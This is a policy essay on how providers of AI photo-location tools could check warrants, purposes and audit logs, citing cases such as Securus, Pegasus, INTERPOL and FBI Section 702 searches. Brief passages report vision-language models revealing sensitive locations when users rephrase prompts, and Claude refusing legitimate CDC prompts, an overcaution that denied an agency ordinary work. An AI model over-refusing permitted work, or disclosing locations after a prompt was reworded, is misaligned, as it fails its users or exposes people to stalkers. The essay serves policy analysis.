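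The British system for approving communications data requests is a better model for a photo-location tool than the one for wiretaps. The requests are numerous, each is fairly quick to assess, and trained staff outside the police can do the work. IPCO received 329,098 such applications in 2024, and its whole budget for 2025/26 is £15.31 million. Even if the entire budget went on those applications, which it doesn't, each would cost less than £50. But IPCO's funding fell by about 4% while demand rose, and it has warned that further cuts could slow its responses, which would delay police investigations.

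### The sheriff's insurance policy

An order protects nobody if the company that receives it doesn't read it. Securus, a Texas company that provides phone services to prisons, also sold American police a way to locate almost any mobile phone in the country within seconds. The location data came from the phone companies through two intermediaries. To run a search, an officer had to upload a warrant or a similar document and certify that it authorised the request.

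Cory Hutcheson, a sheriff in Missouri, used Securus's location service between 2014 and 2017 to locate people without a court order. His alleged targets included a judge and state highway patrol officers. According to the Federal Communications Commission, he made thousands of unauthorised requests, and Securus ran the searches even though the documents he uploaded included his health and car insurance policies and pages from sheriffs' training manuals.

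After The New York Times reported the case in 2018, Senator Ron Wyden said Securus had confirmed to his office that it did not check whether uploaded documents were real court orders. The phone companies had relied on contracts with the intermediaries, the intermediaries on Securus, and Securus on the sheriff's word. Hutcheson pleaded guilty to federal charges and received a six-month prison sentence. In 2024 the Commission fined the four largest carriers almost $200 million for sharing location data without consent, and they contested the fines in court.

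A quick look at the paperwork would have stopped Hutcheson, a rogue official. Software can now do this check at almost no cost, since a language model can tell an insurance policy from a warrant. If a provider relied on this check alone, dishonest officers would just forge better documents, but Securus didn't do even this. Requiring an upload but accepting any document may be worse than requiring none, because everyone further up the chain believes that someone has checked.

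### Judges who approved Pegasus

In Poland the orders were mostly genuine. Adam Bodnar, then justice minister and prosecutor general, told parliament in April 2024 that three state agencies had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. The yearly totals were highest in 2020, at 161, and 2021, at 162. Some of these people were probably serious criminals, but the count doesn't show how many were politicians or lawyers.

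Polish courts had approved the surveillance under the ordinary procedure for secret monitoring. The agencies' applications did not have to name the software, and judges have said they didn't know they were approving Pegasus. Spyware collects far more than a phone tap, which records calls only while it is running. Pegasus let operators go back through ten years of messages belonging to Krzysztof Brejza, the opposition campaign chief. A judge who thought she was allowing three months of listening had also allowed access to old messages, without considering whether that was justified.

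In May 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found that Poland's law on secret surveillance violated the right to privacy, partly because the courts' review was too weak to prevent abuse. As in the Russian case, judges were involved, but the material they received was inadequate.

Spain is harder to judge. In 2022 the head of its intelligence service, the CNI, told a closed parliamentary committee that the service had spied on 18 people in the Catalan independence movement, with approval from the Supreme Court judge who handles its requests. One of them was Pere Aragonès, who was deputy head of the Catalan government when the CNI spied on him and later led it. The CNI suspected him of secretly directing protest groups that had blocked roads and railways. Spain's ombudsman reviewed the 18 approvals and found that they were lawful and gave reasons.

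Supporters of the CNI can point out that a senior judge read the reasons in advance, and that a warrant requires nothing more. Aragonès and his allies reply that the state spied on an elected politician during negotiations over who would govern Spain, and that campaigning for independence is legal. An outsider can't settle this dispute from the published parts of the orders. The case does show that an independent court, with complete paperwork, can authorise surveillance of the government's political opponent.

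Citizen Lab had identified at least 65 Catalans targeted with spyware. Even if they include all 18 approved targets, nobody has produced an order for at least 47 of them. An export licence or contract requiring a warrant wouldn't have helped those people, because nothing in Pegasus ties a particular infection to a particular order.

### Interception systems in the wrong hands

Equipment built for lawful interception also attracts intruders. In 2004 and 2005, unknown attackers secretly turned on the interception functions in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, US officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese state had broken into several American phone companies and copied some of the information the companies gathered for court-ordered surveillance.

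Both networks had the kind of safeguards that SORM lacks. Requiring an employee to act on an order restrains police officers who ask for access, but it does very little against someone who already controls the system. A provider of an AI location tool that collects warrants will create a similar target, because its files would show whom the police in dozens of countries are looking for, and a criminal or a foreign intelligence service would pay to see that. The provider should keep a record of having checked each order and delete its copy of the order once the case allows.

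### Face recognition and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest legal rule requiring a warrant for an AI identification tool. Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned police from using live face identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for particular missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to act against an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack; and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

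Even then, a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding must approve each use in advance, and must limit it in time, place and the people sought. In an emergency, police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, police must stop at once and delete the results. A member state must also pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions.

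The rule would have forbidden the live search that found Glukhin, the Moscow protester, on the underground. Protesting peacefully without notifying the authorities isn't among the listed crimes, so no judge could have approved the search.

The rules for searching recorded footage are less strict. Police need approval from a court or an administrative authority, but they can request it up to 48 hours after starting, and they need no approval for an initial identification of a suspect based on facts directly linked to a crime. This requirement is one of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying those rules to as late as December 2027.

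The gap between live and recorded searches matters. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended a banned one. Officers who film a march and search the footage the next morning will learn the same names as officers with live cameras, so the marchers avoid only the risk of arrest on the spot.

US states differ on whether anyone outside the police must approve a face recognition search. Montana requires a warrant for most police face recognition searches, and Washington requires one for live identification and continuous tracking, with exceptions for emergencies. Massachusetts requires a court order, which has a lower standard than a warrant. Maine lets police request a search without a judge's approval if they find probable cause themselves. Many states have no rule specific to face recognition.

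### Location after Chatrie

The US Supreme Court extended the warrant requirement for location records on 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), the case began in 2019, when a robber took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they got a "geofence" warrant, which names an area and a period of time instead of a person. Google first supplied anonymous location data for 19 accounts that had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. The police then asked for more data on nine of them, and finally for the names behind three, including Okello Chatrie.

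The Court held, six to three, that obtaining this data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that people do not give up their privacy by doing "the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An earlier ruling had covered location records spanning days or months, and NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that this one covers a few hours.

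The justices sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether this warrant was reasonable. They did not free Chatrie or ban geofence warrants. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* explains that lower courts now have to decide whether such a warrant can show probable cause and be specific enough. That will be difficult because, as Macdonald (2026) pointed out in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*, a geofence warrant reverses the usual order of an investigation. The police start with a place and work towards a person they couldn't name to the judge.

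The ruling probably changes little for photo-location tools. It protects records that a phone creates as its owner moves around and that a company then stores. When someone posts a picture publicly, the police already have it, and most courts see working out the street from a chimney in the background as ordinary detective work. Defence lawyers will no doubt argue that using a machine to do this in seconds for thousands of pictures is different. Until a court agrees, an American detective won't need a warrant to use such a tool, and a judge may have no procedure for granting one.

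### How a provider could check an order

A provider could still demand an order before giving its most precise answers. It would have to confirm with the court that the order came from a body with the power to issue it, using contact details it had found itself, as the FBI advises for emergency data requests. A reference number that the court's clerk can match is better evidence than a signature or seal, which are easy to copy.

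The provider also has to check that the search matches the target in the warrant. A phone tap warrant names a number, and the company can see whether the officer has typed the same one. For a photograph, the officer could attach the picture to the warrant application, and the provider could compute its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The tool would then unlock only for that picture. Because detectives crop and sharpen pictures, the tool would have to make those edits itself, starting from the approved original.

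The order's scope limits the kind of answer a provider may give. A judge who permits the police to locate a bedroom hasn't permitted them to name the people in it. If the order covers one picture, the provider should refuse to analyze the other 400 on the suspect's laptop until an order covers them too. Expiry is the easiest check to automate. American wiretap orders last at most 30 days, and a judge has to approve each extension, so a provider could close a case automatically on the date in the order.

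The Zakharov requirement to name a person or a single set of premises is poorly suited to photo-location tools. A detective with a picture of an abused child knows neither, because the purpose of the search is to find the premises. An order to use such a tool should therefore identify the picture and the crime. This is narrower than a geofence warrant, which covers everyone who was in the area.

A warrant requirement needs an exception for emergencies. In 2024 British agencies obtained almost one in five of their hacking warrants (565 of 3,028) through the urgent procedure, in which a Judicial Commissioner reviews the warrant afterwards. A provider could run an urgent search at once and require the order within 24 hours, as the EU does for live face identification. The EU can tell police to delete a result, but an officer who has read an address will remember it. The provider therefore has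 to penalise the unit, for instance by closing its emergency access after one missing order.

A provider that received 2,000 requests a week and spent 15 minutes checking each one would need 500 hours of work a week, or about 13 full-time staff. A large AI company can afford that, but a firm the size of GeoSpy's maker may not be able to. Limiting the requirement to street-level answers about private places would sharply reduce the number of checks.

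The larger problem is false refusals. In countries where the law gives judges no role in this kind of search, a provider that insists on a court order turns away every detective. It could instead accept the closest legal alternative, such as an order from a prosecutor who isn't running the case, and say that this is a weaker safeguard. The rule can't apply to journalists and human-rights researchers, so a provider has to rely on other checks for them.

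### Orders from courts that are not independent

The six-part human-rights test requires oversight by someone who can refuse a request. A provider can't audit a foreign judiciary, but, drawing on the judgments against Russia and Poland, it can ask whether the judge sees evidence or only a summary, whether the law requires reasonable suspicion, whether the order has to name a target, and whether the court learns afterwards what the agency did. Local lawyers will usually know the answers. If the government can remove or transfer judges at will, that should count heavily against a court, however often it refuses requests.

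If the answers are bad, the provider should treat the order only as evidence that the agency really made the request. The provider's decision then depends on its own judgement of the agency and the state. A refusal will annoy honest police in the country, who did everything their own law required.

For countries in the middle, a provider can fix one weakness on its own, which is that judges may not know what tool they are authorizing. It can require the application to describe the tool in plain words, including what it returns and how accurate it is, and ask for an order that repeats the description. Polish judges would then have known what they were signing, as would a judge in Madrid, who might well have approved it anyway.

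A court can also issue orders to the provider itself. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI open a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock it. A company can contest such an order in a country with independent courts, and some companies review every government demand before complying. Where courts aren't independent, a company that refuses could see its local staff imprisoned. A provider that won't accept a court's orders as a reason to grant access should therefore avoid keeping employees, servers or customer records within that court's reach.

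A provider that insists on reading every order can deter some persecutors, whatever the quality of the courts that issue the orders. The FSB told Moscow's councillors that its interception orders were secret and that a phone company could not be allowed to read them. An agency with that rule cannot apply to such a provider without breaking its own secrecy law or getting the law changed. Some persecuting institutions would readily produce the order. Others might look for a supplier that doesn't ask, rather than give a foreign company a signed document naming the journalist they wanted to find.

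## Vetting the purpose of each use

A provider can check the purpose of a search whether or not a judge has approved it. It can list forbidden uses in the contract, or it can read the user's reason for each request and decide whether to answer. A contract clause takes little effort and covers everything a customer does, but the provider has to trust the customer to obey it. Checking each request can expose a customer who breaks the contract, provided somebody can tell a true reason from an invented one.

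### What the AI companies forbid

Four big American providers restrict surveillance in their terms. The OpenAI row below comes from its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November. The Anthropic row combines the company's restatement of its limits on police use with its March 2026 guidance on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Microsoft row comes from a 2024 Biometric Update report on the company's face recognition rules for its Azure OpenAI service, and the Google row comes from its December 2024 policy on generative AI.

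| Company | Tracking and surveillance | Identifying faces | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Restricts surveillance, tracking and profiling; agents may not follow people's movements or online activity without notice or consent | Agents may not use face recognition software or websites | May agree different limits with some government customers |
| OpenAI | No monitoring or profiling through private information without the person's authorisation | No face databases without consent; no live biometric identification in public places | Police, intelligence and national-security uses need prior approval |
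| Google | No tracking or monitoring of people without their consent | No use of biometric data without any consent the law requires | May make exceptions where the public benefit outweighs the harm |
| Microsoft | No persistent tracking of a person without valid consent | No use by US police; no live use on mobile cameras in uncontrolled settings by any police force | Police outside the US have more options |

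Most of these rules depend on consent, which doesn't help distinguish a detective from a persecutor. Neither a kidnapper sought by the police nor a dissident sought by a persecutor has agreed to be found. Read literally, the rules prohibit both searches, so who gets the tool depends on the last column.

The exceptions give the companies a lot of discretion. Anthropic's policy, as ConductAtlas (2026) quotes it, lets the company fit its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments, and its approval covers only that partner and that use. Microsoft has enforced its ban on mass surveillance of civilians at least once, against Israel's Unit 8200.

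OpenAI now requires approval for police use, whereas an earlier version of its policy required approval for national security and intelligence but didn't mention law enforcement. A detective who uploads the kidnapped child's picture through an ordinary ChatGPT account now breaks the rules unless OpenAI has approved the use, while a reporter who does the same with a war photograph needs no approval. This is odd if the aim is to help find children, though it does at least make police forces apply under their own names.

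OpenAI's separate principles for approved governments exclude mass domestic surveillance, defined as a government's mass surveillance of its own population or others within its jurisdiction. The ban covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring and retaliation against people for lawfully exercising their rights. The definition would fit a police force identifying everyone at a march, but it fits badly when an intelligence service is looking for one exile in another country, since that search is neither mass nor domestic. OpenAI would have to refuse it on other grounds, such as the service's record or the ban on assisting gross violations of human rights. The company intends its decisions to build up into something like case law but promises to share that precedent only internally, so outsiders can't check whether it treats similar agencies alike.

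### The Pentagon and "all lawful purposes"

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government came into dispute over contract limits on the use of Anthropic's Claude models. Since March 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used a version of Claude built for national-security customers. Anthropic's terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

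In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might instead force it to provide the models without limits under the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling essential suppliers. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

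Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Department that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The company also warned that Claude could collect more about Americans than its user intended. Lermen and colleagues found that linking accounts costs a few dollars per attempt. At that price, for example, an agency could try to unmask critics in bulk using posts that anyone may lawfully read, and a rule that permits every lawful use may permit this.

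The Department's argument was about who decides how the model may be used. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. A memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael called the company hostile and warned that it might disable or alter its model during operations. Michael also said that, at a December meeting, Anthropic had wanted the Department to call for permission whenever it needed an exception to a limit. He objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Amodei had told the Department, before it acted, that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

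There is a stronger case for letting elected governments set the limits than the one in the memorandum. Voters can remove a government, legislators can question it and courts can overrule it, while a company answers mainly to its shareholders. A company can change its terms when its owners or commercial interests change, as may have begun to happen at NSO. If ten suppliers write ten lists of forbidden uses, an officer has to know which list applies during an operation. If officials had to call a supplier for permission in an emergency, a private firm would have a say over a public decision that it has neither the information nor the mandate to make. Amodei accepted part of this, writing that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. OpenAI's principles go further and leave how governments use AI to "accountable democratic institutions".

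Under an "all lawful uses" term, the executive, not voters, decides what the law allows when the legislature hasn't considered a new technique, often in secret. A vendor with customers in many countries would also have to accept every government's view of its own law, including Russia's law on undesirable organisations. And refusing to sell something is a much smaller power than governing, because the buyer can go elsewhere. For these reasons, a limit that both sides know before they sign seems reasonable. A vendor's right to approve or stop particular operations is much harder to defend, and if Michael's account is right, Anthropic asked for something close to that in the December meeting. A statute would be better than either. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), OpenAI says it supports legislation on domestic surveillance.

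On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and forbade military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. The Intercept (2026) asked how OpenAI could take over the work without running into the same problem.

Contract wording can help limit the purposes a system is used for. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) accepts use "for all lawful purposes" and then names the laws that apply, including the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed to add surveillance protections after a backlash. The new clause bars intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of US persons, including through bought personal data. The Department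 also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that an OpenAI executive had said the contract did not cover the intelligence community's work under the statute that generally governs covert intelligence gathering.

The clause did not reassure EFF, an American digital-rights group, because it depends on what is "consistent with applicable laws" and the government has its own reading of those laws. The word "intentionally" leaves another gap, since agencies often gather Americans' data while targeting someone else. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws as they stand today, so a later change couldn't loosen it.

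The more important difference is where the software runs. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safeguards on them and involves staff with security clearances, which it says lets it verify that the Department keeps to the limits. Anthropic's version for national-security customers scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores. OpenAI's design is better for enforcement, if it works as described. But the software will process an analyst's question about a person, usually without any information about whether a lawful investigation lies behind it.

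Two courts have since reached different conclusions about the label, under different statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the evidence of any sabotage risk was baseless. She noted that the Department was free to choose another vendor. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the majority's view as being that a supplier's good motives do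 not affect whether it is a risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its classified AI workloads off Anthropic.

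For a vendor of location tools, the cost of refusing a customer matters as much as the law. Anthropic presented uncontested evidence that the government's measures, if restored, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The dissenting appeals judge warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. Refusing a small foreign police force costs a vendor one sale, so companies will probably hold to their limits most firmly with the customers that matter least to them.

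### How INTERPOL screens for motive

A contract can restrict how a tool is used, but each search still has to be checked against those restrictions. INTERPOL has long experience with this problem because its red notices ask police around the world to find a person and hold them for extradition. Its constitution bars political, military, religious and racial cases. Since 2016, a task force has reviewed each red notice request before publication, and INTERPOL published more than 12,000 notices in 2023.

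A country requesting a Red Notice from INTERPOL must supply the suspect's identity, a summary of the facts and a valid arrest warrant. If the person is wanted for trial, the crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least two years. Many cases mix ordinary crime with politics, such as a fraud charge against an opposition leader, and INTERPOL's reviewers must decide whether the crime or the politics predominates. They consider the charges and the facts behind them, the suspect's position, which body sent the request, what other countries have said about the case, and the general context. A person who learns of a notice against them can complain to a separate commission, which can order INTERPOL to delete it.

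The screening has missed some clear cases. Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer, had refugee status in Australia when Thai police arrested him in Bangkok in November 2018 on a red notice from Bahrain. INTERPOL's own policy bars notices against refugees at the request of the country they fled. INTERPOL withdrew the notice within days, but Thailand held him for more than two months. Moroccan police arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur computer engineer, in July 2021 on a notice that China had requested. INTERPOL cancelled it the following month after receiving new information, but he stayed in prison until 2025.

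Countries can also bypass the review by sending an alert called a diffusion directly to other police forces. INTERPOL has often examined these alerts only after they went out. Russia used one in 2017 against Bill Browder, a financier who campaigns for sanctions on Russian officials, after INTERPOL had refused to issue notices against him. In January 2026 the BBC and the French outlet Disclose reported on leaked INTERPOL files showing that complaints had overturned hundreds of Russia's requests, all of which had either passed the first check or bypassed it.

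INTERPOL's reviewers have a great advantage over the provider of a location tool because they know who the police are looking for. They can search for the name and find that the alleged fraudster edits an opposition newspaper. The provider may receive only a photograph of a room, with no name. But a persecutor hunting an exile usually knows who the exile is and lacks only the address, so a provider should ask every official user whom they are looking for and search for that name before answering. An officer who knows the name can claim not to, but that is a lie about a checkable fact, and the provider can hold it against the whole unit if the truth comes out.

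The workload is a harder obstacle. A provider that received 2,000 requests a week would have 104,000 a year to check, more than eight times the number of red notices INTERPOL published in 2023. It would have to limit this kind of check to requests for a person's street-level location.

### Yahoo and the charge of leaking state secrets

Internet companies judge government requests too, usually with less information than INTERPOL has. In April 2004 Shi Tao, a journalist in Changsha, China, used a Yahoo account to email a pro-democracy website abroad. He sent it his notes on official instructions about the coming anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. State security officers in Beijing asked Yahoo's Chinese operation for the account's records, and it provided them. In 2005 a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison for illegally providing state secrets to foreign entities.

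Yahoo told the US Congress in 2006 that it had not known the nature of the investigation. The following year the Dui Hua Foundation, a human-rights group, published the officers' request, which accurately named the offence they were investigating. A reviewer could have checked the letterhead, the signature and the statute and found all three in order. To reject the request, the reviewer would have had to know that China applied its secrecy laws to journalism and be willing to refuse. Yahoo said that refusing would have exposed its local employees to criminal penalties.

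Yahoo, Google and Microsoft helped found the Global Network Initiative in 2008, which commits its members to reading government demands narrowly and resisting those that conflict with human rights. Big companies also began publishing how often they comply with such demands. In the second half of 2014, Twitter gave at least some information in response to about 80% of American requests, but to none of the 356 from Turkey or the 108 from Russia.

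A rate of zero suggests that Twitter was judging the state more than the individual requests. Some of those 356 Turkish requests may have concerned real threats or child abuse, and Twitter refused them all. This is an effective way to avoid another case like Shi Tao's. But it amounts to agency vetting and hinders honest police in the same way, and it does not help a company judge a request from a country whose requests it normally accepts.

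### Whether a model can judge the purpose

A model could read every request, which no team of reviewers can do, but it would have to judge from the picture and the conversation how much to reveal. Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on this judgment in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* Contextual integrity is the idea that sharing information is proper when it fits the expectations of the setting it came from, so a tourist's photograph of a cathedral and one of a child's bedroom call for different answers. The models could locate the photographs precisely, but in sensitive settings they often revealed more than people thought proper, and users could get round their caution by changing the prompt. Chen and colleagues found the same fault in smaller models.

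Those tests concern the picture. The nearest evidence on what users claim about themselves is older and concerns text. In a 2024 study of GPT-3.5, Li, Chen and Saphra put short biographies in front of identical requests and found that the model refused more often when the supposed user was younger, female or Asian American. These traits have nothing to do with whether a request is proper, and a user can easily make up a biography.

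People with excellent reasons for their requests can also be refused. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic fixed this by working with the agency on access suited to its mission. Anthropic already knew who the customer was, so it could base the fix on the account instead of a better explanation in the prompt.

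A stated reason is useful only to the extent that it is harder for a liar to give than for an honest person, and that difficulty comes from independent confirmation. Suppose again that 1,000 people apply and 20 are persecutors. If all 1,000 write that they are looking for a missing child, the statement screens out nobody, and 2% of the approved users are persecutors. Now suppose the provider requires a case that an independent child-protection office can confirm, which 90% of the honest applicants and 5% of the persecutors can supply. It approves 882 honest applicants and one persecutor, but it also turns away 98 honest people, about five for every persecutor it stops.

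Even so, AI companies do catch people from what they type. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts whose users wanted help with a tool to monitor posts about protests in Western countries, apparently for Chinese security services. In October 2025 it described a user who wanted a proposal for a system to compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, with police records. Another had asked who funded an account critical of the Chinese government. The users caught in these cases, and in the 2026 dissident-intimidation case, all described their purpose openly.

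Nobody can tell from the bans how many careful users got through. Company totals don't help either. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but that figure covers every kind of violation. Even if a model's judgement of purpose mostly catches careless people, it is still worth having, because it is nearly free and careless people can do great harm. But that judgement shouldn't be the reason for giving anyone a street address.

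### One photograph, three stated purposes

Suppose three accounts upload the same picture of a person beside a window, with a chimney and half a shop sign visible outside, and each asks which street it was taken on. The first user claims to be a detective looking for a missing twelve-year-old. The second claims to be a police officer with a warrant for a fugitive accused of fraud. The third says, "This is me at home, and I want to know whether strangers could find the place."

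| Stated purpose | Costs nothing to invent | What a reviewer could verify | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing child | The story, the urgency, a case number | Whether a child-protection office, reached through a number the provider found itself, has the case; whether the person pictured could be twelve | Whether the child ran away from someone who is now using the police to find them |
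| Fraud suspect | The charge, and a claim not to know the suspect's name | Whether the court issued the warrant; whether the named person is a journalist, politician or refugee | Whether the suspect committed the fraud |
| Own home | Everything in the message | Whether the user can take a new picture from the same window with a code the provider has just sent | Whether the user lives there or is only visiting |

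Without verification, a stalker's best cover story may be that they are checking their own privacy, because that claim names no agency a reviewer could telephone. If the user says a photo was taken from their own window, asking for a new picture from that window is a good test, since a person who doesn't know where the window is can't take one. The request would also annoy many honest users who only want a quick answer about their privacy.

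An easier option for the provider is to give each user an answer that serves the stated purpose and little else. For example, the tool can tell someone worried about their own photo that the shop sign and the chimney give away the location, and that cropping out the window would help, without naming the street. An honest user gets everything they asked for, while a stalker learns that the sign is worth a closer look, which he could probably see for himself.

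The same idea works for the police, though less smoothly. A detective who wants a child found should be content for the provider to send the address to a child-protection unit that can reach the child. An officer pursuing a fraud suspect abroad needs the police there to make the arrest, so the provider can send the address to them. Insisting on having the address personally is some reason for suspicion, but an honest detective may also insist because she has promised the parents or doesn't trust the other force to act quickly.

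The provider should send the address to the police in the country where the picture was taken. If the girl in the picture fled across a border from a father in the security services, her own country's missing-child register will list her, its child-protection office will confirm the case, and the request will pass every check in the table. The local police can visit her and ask why she left before they tell anyone that they have found her.

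## Keeping logs and reading them

A user who gives a false reason and passes every check will get an answer. Anyone who later wants to know what happened depends on the audit log, which protects people only if someone reads it.

### What a useful log contains

A reader who knows nothing about the case should be able to reconstruct the search from the log and test the reason for it.

| Entry | What a reader can do with it |
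|---|---|
| Who searched, and from which device | Notice one login in use in two places, as when federal agents used a local officer's Flock password |
| The picture, face, account or number plate | Count repeated searches for the same person |
| The reason in the user's own words, with a case number | Compare the reason with the case file |
| Who approved the search, and when | Check that approval came before the search |
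| What the tool returned, and whether the user exported it | Work out whom to warn |
| Requests that a supervisor or the tool refused | See who keeps trying |

Who reads the logs matters as much as what they record. A supervisor knows the cases, but may be a friend of the person who searched or may have ordered the search. The tool's provider can compare searches across hundreds of agencies but can't open their case files. An inspector or court outside the agency can demand the files but knows little about the agency's daily work. At least one reader has to be someone the agency's chief can't overrule.

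A log is as attractive to intruders as a store of warrants. A provider can encrypt the pictures and names in its log, give the key only to the reviewers, and delete old entries on a fixed date. But deleting entries too early destroys evidence of abuses that take years to discover.

### The FBI's searches of intercepted messages

The best-documented test of logging and review is the FBI's experience with Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies, without a court order for each target. Some of those foreigners write to Americans, so the agencies collect Americans' messages too. The FBI receives the messages of about 3% of the targets, and its staff can search them by name, phone number or email address. A search that uses a term tied to an American is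 called a US-person query. The person searching must have specific facts that make the search reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence.

The fullest account is DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog. From about 2016, lawyers in the department's National Security Division, who review samples of the FBI's searches, found more and more improper ones. In 2018 the secret court that supervises the surveillance programme ruled that the FBI's practice broke both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. One of its complaints was that the FBI, unlike the other agencies that search this data, did not make its staff write down why they were searching for an American, so reviewers had little to check.

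In 2019 the FBI began requiring staff to give a reason for their searches, but it let them pick one from a list. Serious violations continued through 2020 and 2021. Staff searched for people arrested in connection with the 2020 protests, for members of Congress, and for more than 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. Officials found that staff had no specific facts to support these searches. That is a milder charge than persecution, but a persecuting institution would also want to search for a politician's donors. Outside lawyers discovered the searches because the FBI had to show them its records.

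The FBI then changed the system in stages. The counts below come from the Inspector General and, for 2025, from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

| Twelve months to the end of November | Search terms tied to Americans | Changes during the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | A new internal audit office |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Staff must opt in to search Section 702 data; a lawyer approves batches of 100 or more searches; reasons in the user's own words |
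| 2022 | 119,383 | Prior approval to search for politicians, journalists and religious figures |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Escalating penalties; staff write the reason before searching; a lawyer approves every batch |
| 2024 | 5,518 | A new law requires prior approval and a later audit of every US-person query |
| 2025 | 7,413 | No major change |

The number of queries did fall, but the figures overstate the drop. One investigation into foreign hackers accounted for most of the jump in 2021, so 2020 is a fairer starting point. The count in 2025 was still 99% lower than in 2020. The FBI now counts unique terms, so ten searches for the same email address count once. But if one term in a batch of 50 relates to an American, all 50 count as US-person queries.

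Other official figures are counted differently. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which the board's staff wrote and the board never voted on, gives totals for the two halves of 2021 that add up to 3,394,053. This is about 430,000 more than the table's figure, probably because it includes repeats. Justice Department lawyers reviewed about 9,089 US-person queries in the year from 20 April 2024. That number may also include repeats, and it covers different months from the 5,518.

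### Which measures worked

The Justice Department lawyers found 127 improper searches among those 9,089, so 98.6% followed the rules. *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet dated 25 March, gives a later compliance rate of 98.9% but doesn't state the period it covers. The share of reviewed searches that failed the basic legal standard clearly fell, from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 and then to under 1%, although the earlier rates came from samples of field offices and are not strictly comparable.

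Most of the remaining errors were slips. Of the 68 searches that failed the legal standard, 37 contained typing errors and 13 lacked a required limit, such as a type of case. Only 18 lacked enough facts to justify them. About half of the 127 met the standard but broke a procedural rule, usually because the user went ahead without a lawyer's approval.

The Inspector General didn't try to measure each reform separately, because the FBI introduced so many within a few years. The strongest evidence is for changes to the software. Until mid-2021 the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user excluded it. As a result, many staff searched it without knowing. Excluding the data by default removed most of those accidental searches. The secret court compared three-month periods before and after the change and could find no other explanation for the drop in searches.

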